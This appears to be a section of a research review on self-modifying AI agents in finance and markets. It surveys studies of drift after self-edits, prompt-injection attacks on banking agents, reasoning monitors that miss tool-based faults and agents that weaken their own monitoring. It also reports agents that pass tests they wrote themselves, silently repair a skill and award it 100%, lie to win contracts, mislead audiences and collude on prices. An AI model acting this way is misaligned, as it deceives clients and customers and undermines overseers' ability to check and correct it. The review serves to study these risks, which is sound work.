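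*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with an unmodified one. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT 5.6 Luna and worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. In each sequence, the self-modifying agent first did five ordinary tasks and could edit one part of itself: its instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched off editing and gave both agents five more tasks, each with a safe solution.

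The modified agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unmodified ones. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the unmodified agents did so in none. Das and colleagues searched for tests that the modified agent would fail and the unmodified one would pass, so these counts do not measure how often modification causes harm. Across all the candidate tasks, the modified agents failed 32.2% of the time and the unmodified ones 24.3%. Even this gap may be too large, because the search kept revising tasks to make the modified agent fail.

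Edits to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for edits to instructions and 37.1% for edits to memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, not by default. An assistant that later uses such a tool may expose those details while still trying to help its user. The failures do not require a change in the agent's goal, and they fit Chen and colleagues' argument that legitimate information becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it too widely.

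### A wrong lesson can look like a new goal

An experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell a changed goal from a mistake. Agents solved mathematics problems either directly, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents gained experience on easy problems, where the tool was usually unnecessary, and the researchers then tested them on hard ones.

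One model, which the researchers had trained to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at first and on 17.2% after five rounds. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Using the tool less reduced penalties by only about 0.20 points per hard problem (0.401 × 0.5) and reduced rewards by 0.70 points (0.14 × 5). Since continued tool use would have earned more points, the model had probably generalized incorrectly from easy problems. Someone reading its log could mistake this error for a change in its objective from answering correctly to avoiding penalties.

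If a trading agent stops buying insurance against crashes after five calm years, it may have misjudged the risk, or it may now give less weight to losses because its objective has changed. The firm's response should depend on which happened, because better data could correct a misjudgement but would not help if the objective had changed.

### What happens over many successive changes

Few studies follow an agent through a long series of edits. The longest series of prompt edits is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), which let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations and decided whether to adopt it. Depending on the run, the model was told to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever it liked. Some runs stopped after one change, while one reached 101.

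All six models wrote values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values remained through even the longest series of edits. This is mild evidence that repeated editing doesn't always wear away an agent's values. However, Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, not the agents' behavior, and the models had no firm's objective to preserve. Other parts of the prompts changed a great deal. When told to become happier, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI from its prompt by the tenth version.

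Stroganov also tested whether edits meant as improvements had improved anything. In each of 76 comparisons across five models, a model answered the same test question under its old and new prompts. It then judged the two answers under the old prompt, without being told which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. This method is close to the rule that a firm should score both versions by the old version's standard.

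The new version won 18 comparisons, the old version won 16, and the other 42 showed no reliable difference. None of GPT-4o's 20 comparisons showed a reliable difference, although the model kept describing its edits as major advances. A long log of modifications may therefore record little real change, and an agent's own account of an edit is poor evidence of its effect. For GPT-5.1, the old version won eight comparisons and the new version won three, mainly because the new prompts led to longer, vaguer answers.

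### An audit of banking agents

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) is the most relevant test for a financial firm. Li and Zhu gave Qwen 3.7 Flash a set of harmless tasks in a simulated online bank and let it learn from them once, using one of several methods. In one method, SkillOpt, the agent revises a written list of skills. In another, ReasoningBank, it stores lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones.

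The researchers then tested the agents on ordinary tasks, and again with hostile content in the data the agents could read. They repeated the whole process three times. A change was unauthorised if it left the account in a state the user's request did not justify, for example because money went to the wrong person.

| Measure | Unmodified | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
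| Contact with hostile content | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attack succeeded, once in contact | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attack succeeded, all attacked cases | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Unauthorised account changes, all attacked cases | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

SkillOpt made the agent better at its job but less safe. The agent's new skills included instructions to look through past transactions and files before acting, which helps with ordinary tasks but also exposes it to more hostile content. When the agent did encounter such content, it was slightly less likely than before to do what the attacker wanted.

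The overall success rate of attacks is the contact rate multiplied by the success rate after contact. For the unmodified agent this is 0.820 × 0.605, or 49.6%, and for the SkillOpt agent it is 0.943 × 0.562, or 53.0%. If contact had stayed at 82%, the SkillOpt agent's rate would have fallen to about 46%. Extra contact also seems to explain almost all of the rise in unauthorised changes, provided such changes rarely happened without contact. Their rate divided by the contact rate is 0.71 for the unmodified agent and 0.73 for the SkillOpt agent.

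The audit therefore found that the agent had become less safe, but did not show that its goal had changed. Someone who wanted exactly what the bank wanted might also have decided to read more files. The result is more worrying for a firm that relies on goal preservation alone, because an agent could keep its goal and still become easier for outsiders to misuse. A fixed core that required the user's approval for every new payee would address this danger more directly than checking the agent's goal.

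ReasoningBank improved the agent's work slightly more and left the rate of unauthorised changes almost the same, so a gain in ability does not have to reduce safety. But the evidence is limited to one main model, a simulated bank and a single round of learning. Results also varied between runs. With SkillOpt, unauthorised changes rose by 0.7, 12.2 and 17.8 percentage points in the three runs, so a firm that tried it only once might have seen almost no increase.

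### Would the firm notice?

A firm that looked only at completed tasks would have judged SkillOpt a clear success. A safety score can also mislead, because an agent may look safe when it is broken. This happened with Agent Workflow Memory, the third method in the audit. At first, attacks on this agent succeeded in only 19.5% of cases, but it also completed only 31.9% of ordinary tasks. Its stored workflows had led it to write commands in a format that the banking software ignored, so it did nothing in 70% of runs. When Li and Zhu removed the formatting marks, it completed 75.6% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded in 57.5% of cases.

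Scores can also rise because the evaluator has changed. Suppose a language model grades the trading agent's reports, and the agent's edits also affect the instructions for grading. The average grade rises from 70 to 80 over a year. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving old versions of the agent and the evaluator, so that the firm can score each agent with each evaluator. The results might look like this:

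| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70 | 79 |
| New agent | 71 | 80 |

Nine of the ten points come from looser scoring by the evaluator, and only one comes from improvement in the agent. A firm that kept only the latest evaluator could not have worked this out. But an evaluator that never changes will miss new kinds of failure, so the firm should add new tests while continuing to run the old ones.

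Even a fixed evaluator can fail to detect a steady decline in an agent's ability. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a benchmark scores each task under a time limit, every update in a series can raise the score while reducing the number of tasks the agent would eventually get right. For example, suppose an agent can do ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and destroys the ability to do another. After five updates, the agent scores five but can do only five tasks.

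The agent in this example doesn't have to cheat. A trading firm could face the same problem if its acceptance test measured profit over one quarter. An edit that raised this quarter's fees but drove clients away next year would pass. A longer test would reveal the loss, so a firm could run quick tests on every edit and a much longer one occasionally.

Tests that the agent writes for itself are the least reliable. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to play video games, along with tests of those programs. In all 35 combinations of model and game with valid tests, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than choosing moves at random. Some agents had found a good strategy but later replaced it with one based on mistaken assumptions, and their revised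 tests relied on the same assumptions.

*AEVAL* (2026) describes a similar failure in a commercial product. An agent was assigned to test a skill that a developer had submitted, and the skill failed because a setting was missing. The agent repaired the skill without telling anyone, ran it again, wrote its checks after seeing the output and awarded a score of 100%. The score therefore applied to the repaired skill rather than the developer's version. Steward's agents also graded their own sales far too generously, so its designers moved the scoring into code.

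An agent could make this mistake when modifying itself, even while trying to be helpful. A firm can reduce the risk by having someone else write the tests before the agent makes its edit, and by preventing the agent from changing anything while the tests run.

### Can a firm watch the agent's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check this text for signs of trouble. Das and colleagues found that modified agents running on Kimi K2.5 kept an unsupported claim in 69.6% of their reasoning texts, compared with 43.3% for unmodified agents. A monitor that combined statistical classifiers with a language model caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

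The monitor caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed edits to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed edits to tools. If the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look harmless until the agent uses the tool. The firm would therefore also have to inspect tools and outputs. The monitor could not be used with Grok 4.3, whose supplier encrypts the raw reasoning. A firm that buys access to a model may have the same problem.

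An agent may also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

These findings weaken any plan that lets an agent modify itself freely and relies on reading its reasoning to catch drift. They matter less to a firm that also checks what the agent does, using records the agent cannot alter. For example, drift in a trading agent can do harm only if it eventually affects the agent's orders, which the firm can read even if the model shows no reasoning.

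### What would settle the question

The experiments so far show that modified agents can break limits that earlier versions respected. They do not establish how often this happens in ordinary use, or whether the agents' goals change. Most studies of long series of edits do not run an unmodified agent alongside for comparison, and the studies that include one cover few edits. Chen and colleagues add that researchers have rarely repaired a harmful change and then let the agent continue modifying itself to see whether the problem returned.

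A better experiment would follow a trading agent through at least 50 successive modifications, or about a year of weekly edits. The firm would start several pairs of identical agents. Only one agent in each pair could modify itself, but both would see the same prices and use the same version of the language model. An outside evaluator that neither agent could change would score them throughout. If both agents in a pair became more cautious, the market would be a more likely cause than the edits. The firm would need several pairs because a single run can be misleading, as in the banking audit.

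This design would show whether self-modification causes drift, but not whether changes to the updater make the drift worse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that comparing the results of two improvement procedures does not show which is better if they work on agents that have already developed differently. Pu and colleagues propose starting both procedures from the same saved agent with equal resources. A firm could take its January agent, have the January and June updaters each make ten edits to a separate copy, and compare how far each copy drifts.

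The firm could also test whether the agent's goal or its beliefs changed by giving both agents choices that state the profit and risk. In the earlier example, an agent that subtracts twice the risk from the profit picks a $10 million profit with a $3 million risk over a $14 million profit with a $6 million risk. If the modified agent picks the $14 million option, it cannot have misjudged the profit or risk, because the question stated both. It may still have misunderstood the question, so the firm would need many cases with different wording. About 200 cases per agent would usually be enough to detect a rise in risky choices from 10% to 20%.

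Such a test costs little, and the firm can run it without waiting for a crash. Its main weakness is that an agent may recognise the questions as a test and answer differently from how it trades. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models suspected a test. The firm could make this less likely by putting the choices into ordinary daily requests. It could also check whether the agent's real orders imply the same weight on risk as its answers.

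## Does the market reward or punish the drift?

Drift would worry firms less if competition removed the agents that drifted. Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that drop limits protecting other people, while Boudry and Friederich think people can select for good behaviour. If Hendrycks is right, a firm might lose business by preserving its agent's goal. Several research teams have run simulated markets to see which agents do well.

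### A market that charges for length

Pilgrim and colleagues put 20 agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote.

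An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement received an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers told a language model to vary the prompt but gave it no information about payments. The agents did not know the payment rule either, and they had no memory or feedback. In a version without selection, nobody paid anything, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

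| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Fines and token charges both put strong pressure on the agents. With fines, an agent that answers correctly with probability p earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − p) a round, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. It loses 215 a round at 37% accuracy and gains 70 at 94%. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 each time and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. It would break even at 100 tokens.

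Selection for short answers in that market also selected for wrong ones, although the market did not reward inaccuracy itself. Agents that write out their working get more answers right, and the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82. Prompts from the last rounds include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", whereas prompts from the market with fines include "Double-check your calculations".

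Without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it may mean that the rewriting model tends to add advice about working carefully. If so, part of the rise to 94% would have happened without any fines. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because accuracy moved in the opposite direction without selection. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all the final agents descended from a single original agent, which never happened without selection.

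No agent in this experiment edited its own prompt, so the drift came from the choice of which agents to copy. The first term of the Price equation measures this effect. A firm that kept its cheapest agents without checking their work could get the same drift.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The accurate agents wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the short-answer agents and made 0.84 fewer errors. They would earn more only if each error cost more than about 337 units (283/0.84). If the fine were 500 units, clients would have to catch about two-thirds of the errors to reach that average cost. The pay per answer would also have to rise, since 443 tokens cost far more than 100 units.

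The timing of fines also matters. At the original pay, an agent that wrote 443 tokens per answer would go bankrupt in the third round. If clients discovered errors only in the fourth round, the fines on its careless rivals would come too late to save it.

The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, arithmetic, which a real client could check with a calculator. Its results are more relevant to work that nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, and that in some fields people cannot verify the answers or don't bother to.

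### Winning contracts by lying

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile with its real costs and abilities, but the client sees only what the bidders say. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs at least 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both terms.

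After a five-turn session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. The table covers the runs in which the prompt neither allowed nor forbade lying.

| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Sessions with a falsehood before | Sessions with a falsehood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
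| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Every model won more contracts after the rewrite, and every model lied in more sessions. But each model already lied in at least 84% of sessions before the rewrite, which added only four to eight percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that self-modification makes honest agents dishonest. It does show that five of these six models, all from 2025, lied to a client in more than 85% of sessions without anyone suggesting it.

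The rise in contracts won is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from the bidding format rather than the rewriting. The figures from before the rewrite match those for bidding with a single message, where the two bidders' win rates added up to at most 12%, so most contracts apparently went to nobody. The rewriting agents took part in five-turn sessions, and in debates between agents that had not rewritten anything, one of the two bidders always won.

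GPT-4o played the client and also judged which statements were false. Two people who checked 50 sessions agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and mostly agreed with its judgements about deception. Ying and colleagues also report that the share of turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 points, but this measure is less reassuring. When each bidder sends only one message, this share should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, yet for Qwen the two figures before the rewrite are 52% and 88%.

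Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy do worse and die out. A single rewrite by each agent cannot show this, because the test requires a population of deceptive bidders, some honest newcomers and many rounds of selection.

Agents given honest guidance sometimes won too. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract after being told to compete without lying, although GPT-4o still found falsehoods in about 40% of Gemini's turns. Strategies from deceptive guidance carried over better to new scenarios. Qwen won all nine of them with deceptive guidance and about two-thirds with honest guidance.

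In the simulation, the client never finds out whether the winner kept its promises, so lying carries no penalty. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term reputation. If, for example, lying raises an agent's chance of winning a contract from 30% to 45%, and the contract brings a profit of $10,000, lying is worth $1,500 per bid. If clients discover half of the winners' lies, a penalty of about $6,700 per discovery would cancel the gain, because 0.45 × 0.5 × $6,700 is about $1,500. If they discover only one lie in ten, the penalty would have to be about $33,300. The operator of a marketplace could impose such penalties even if the bidders' own firms would not. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) takes this approach, with penalties to an agent's reputation.

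### Training on what an audience likes

Competition can also change an agent's weights. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

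The trained model then competed with the original on new material, and GPT-4o checked the trained model's messages against the source, such as a product description. The table shows results for the variant that used comments. It lists each gain with the harm for the same model and method, which the paper's abstract does not always do.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
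|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were prompted to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell which one was accurate.

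Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading, but it gained almost nothing from this. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more accurate and still attracted more attention, so gaining attention does not always require false claims.

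The gains also carried over to real people, at least in sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But they too chose between descriptions and did not buy or use the products. A shop would lose some of its gains if customers returned a case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou argue that the public usually bears such costs unless the law holds the firm liable.

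The researchers trained the agents in this experiment, but a firm's updater could do the same automatically. An advisory agent that kept whichever edits led more clients to accept its recommendations would select for persuasive advice, and clients might not discover for years whether the advice was good.

### When the drift pays the firm

A firm has even less reason to correct its agent if the agent's behaviour raises profits at customers' expense. Pricing agents can do this without being told to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent's top priority was its own firm's long-run profit, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. After each period, each agent wrote down plans and insights that it read before setting its next price, so it was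 editing its own memory.

Under the paper's demand formula, with a unit cost of 1, two firms that each maximised their current profit would settle at a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. GPT-4 agents charged 1.69 on average under one prompt. Under a second prompt, which put more emphasis on profit and did not mention undercutting, they charged more and earned close to the monopoly profit. Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the second prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79.

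To test how much an agent's notes affect its prices, they also went back to an early period, replaced the notes with one sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the market again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An agent that wrote such a sentence for itself would still be following its instruction to maximise profit, but customers would pay more.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model read the records after each round of simulated markets and rewrote the strategic advice that both agents used. After three rounds, the agents' total profit had not changed significantly, but each agent's profit was closer to the level it would have under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The improvement carried over to new markets. The revised advice included raising prices when the competitor did and keeping a stable gap between the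 two prices.

Tian's updater served both competitors and aimed to raise their combined profit, so the improved coordination is not surprising. The set-up resembles two firms buying their agents from the same supplier. The result does not show that separate updaters, each working for one firm, would produce the same advice.

High prices alone do not prove that agents are colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion requires each firm to expect punishment from rivals if it cuts its price. To test for this, they copied a simulated market in the middle of a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the rival's next moves with its moves in the original. If the rival responds so strongly that the cut loses money, the agents are enforcing the high price.

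Small models trained against copies of themselves settled near the competitive price and ignored their rivals. Training against a rival that often undercut them taught the models to match its cuts. When two copies of such a model then competed, they held prices high and punished a cut in four of nine training runs. GPT-5.2 also matched cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. These sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling after 100 periods in two of them, so the two results are hard to compare.

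Prices also depend on the agents' harness. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high if they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive level. A self-modifying agent that changed how it stored market history might therefore raise or lower prices without changing its goal. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that real firms also use different models and prompts, which may make coordination harder, and Tran and Yu cite it for the finding that agents collude less when they differ.

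Similar behaviour can occur in trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) with simulated traders that learned from their profits. Without any agreement or communication, the traders reacted less strongly to private information than they normally would under competition, and so earned more than competitive profits. Other investors lost out because prices reflected less information and trading became harder. In some cases the threat of punishment deterred the traders from competing more aggressively, while in others they had all learned the same bias.

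Whether this counts as drift depends on what the firm wants. If the firm cares only about profit, the agent serves it well. If it also wants to stay within competition law, it is taking a risk. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." However, competition law mainly targets agreements between people and may not cover agents that never agreed to anything.

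### Agents kept the traits that earned money

In all these markets, the traits that made money persisted. Agents stayed accurate where errors were expensive and became terse where words cost money. Bidders and sellers became more persuasive, and pricing agents protected their margins. Traits that earned nothing changed as a side effect of the ones that did, for better or worse. In the arithmetic market, answers became less accurate as they got shorter, but Llama's social media posts became more truthful as they became more popular.

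This supports part of Hendrycks's argument. Competition did not protect honesty or accuracy when nobody paid for them, even if the instructions required them. But the arithmetic market with fines also supports Boudry and Friederich, since agents with the same starting prompts became careful under a different payment rule. Whether competing agents keep to the intended objective depends largely on whether someone notices and penalizes departures from it.

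### Where errors become expensive soon enough

A penalty affects which version of an agent survives only if it arrives before the firm has copied that version many times. Such early penalties are most likely for agents that carry out trades, because a firm can compare the price of each trade with the market price a few minutes later and may make thousands of trades a day. An edit that made execution worse would show up quickly, and the firm would usually lose money or hear from a client that makes the same comparison.

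An agent's choice of which assets to hold is harder to judge. A small fall in average profit can take more than a year to detect, and a rise in crash risk can take much longer. In the earlier example of two risk weights, the bolder agents almost completely replaced the cautious ones within ten rounds of copying, or two and a half years if firms copied agents every quarter. A crash after that would punish the bolder agents, but firms would have few cautious ones left to copy.

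Lending has a similar delay because borrowers may default years after an agent approves their loans. The problem may be worse with advice, because clients may never notice what it costs them, as the Schwab case suggests. Customers can see that a collusive price is high, but they cannot punish a seller by going elsewhere if every seller charges the same price.

A firm can penalise errors before the market does by checking a sample of its agent's work and deducting errors from the agent's score before deciding which version to keep. In the arithmetic example, the penalty for an error had to be about 337 units. If the firm checked one answer in 20, it would have to deduct about 6,740 for each error it found to keep the average penalty the same. A single unlucky check would then bankrupt a good agent that started with 1,000, so the firm should average the results over many answers before removing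 any agent. This works for errors the firm can recognise and wants to prevent, but not for higher fees or collusive prices that the firm is happy to have.

### What is missing from the field

None of these experiments took place in a real market with real money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, finds that most evidence on collusion, herding and manipulation comes from simulations and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market. A single firm can't answer the question from its own records, because it sees only its own agents.

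Some early signs come from pricing. Fish and colleagues report that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is consistent with collusion, but better demand forecasts could also raise markups without any coordination, and firms whose markups were already growing may have been more likely to buy the software.

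A more direct test would need the history of agents' versions at many firms, with each firm's reasons for keeping or dropping a version. Researchers could then see whether versions that broke a limit or misled customers lasted longer than others with similar abilities. They would also need to know whether and when the firm paid for the harm. A marketplace that introduced refunds for broken promises in some regions before others would offer a useful comparison, because the same agents would face different penalties at the same time. Firms have little reason to volunteer evidence that their most profitable agent is also their least honest, but regulators could ask for the version histories.
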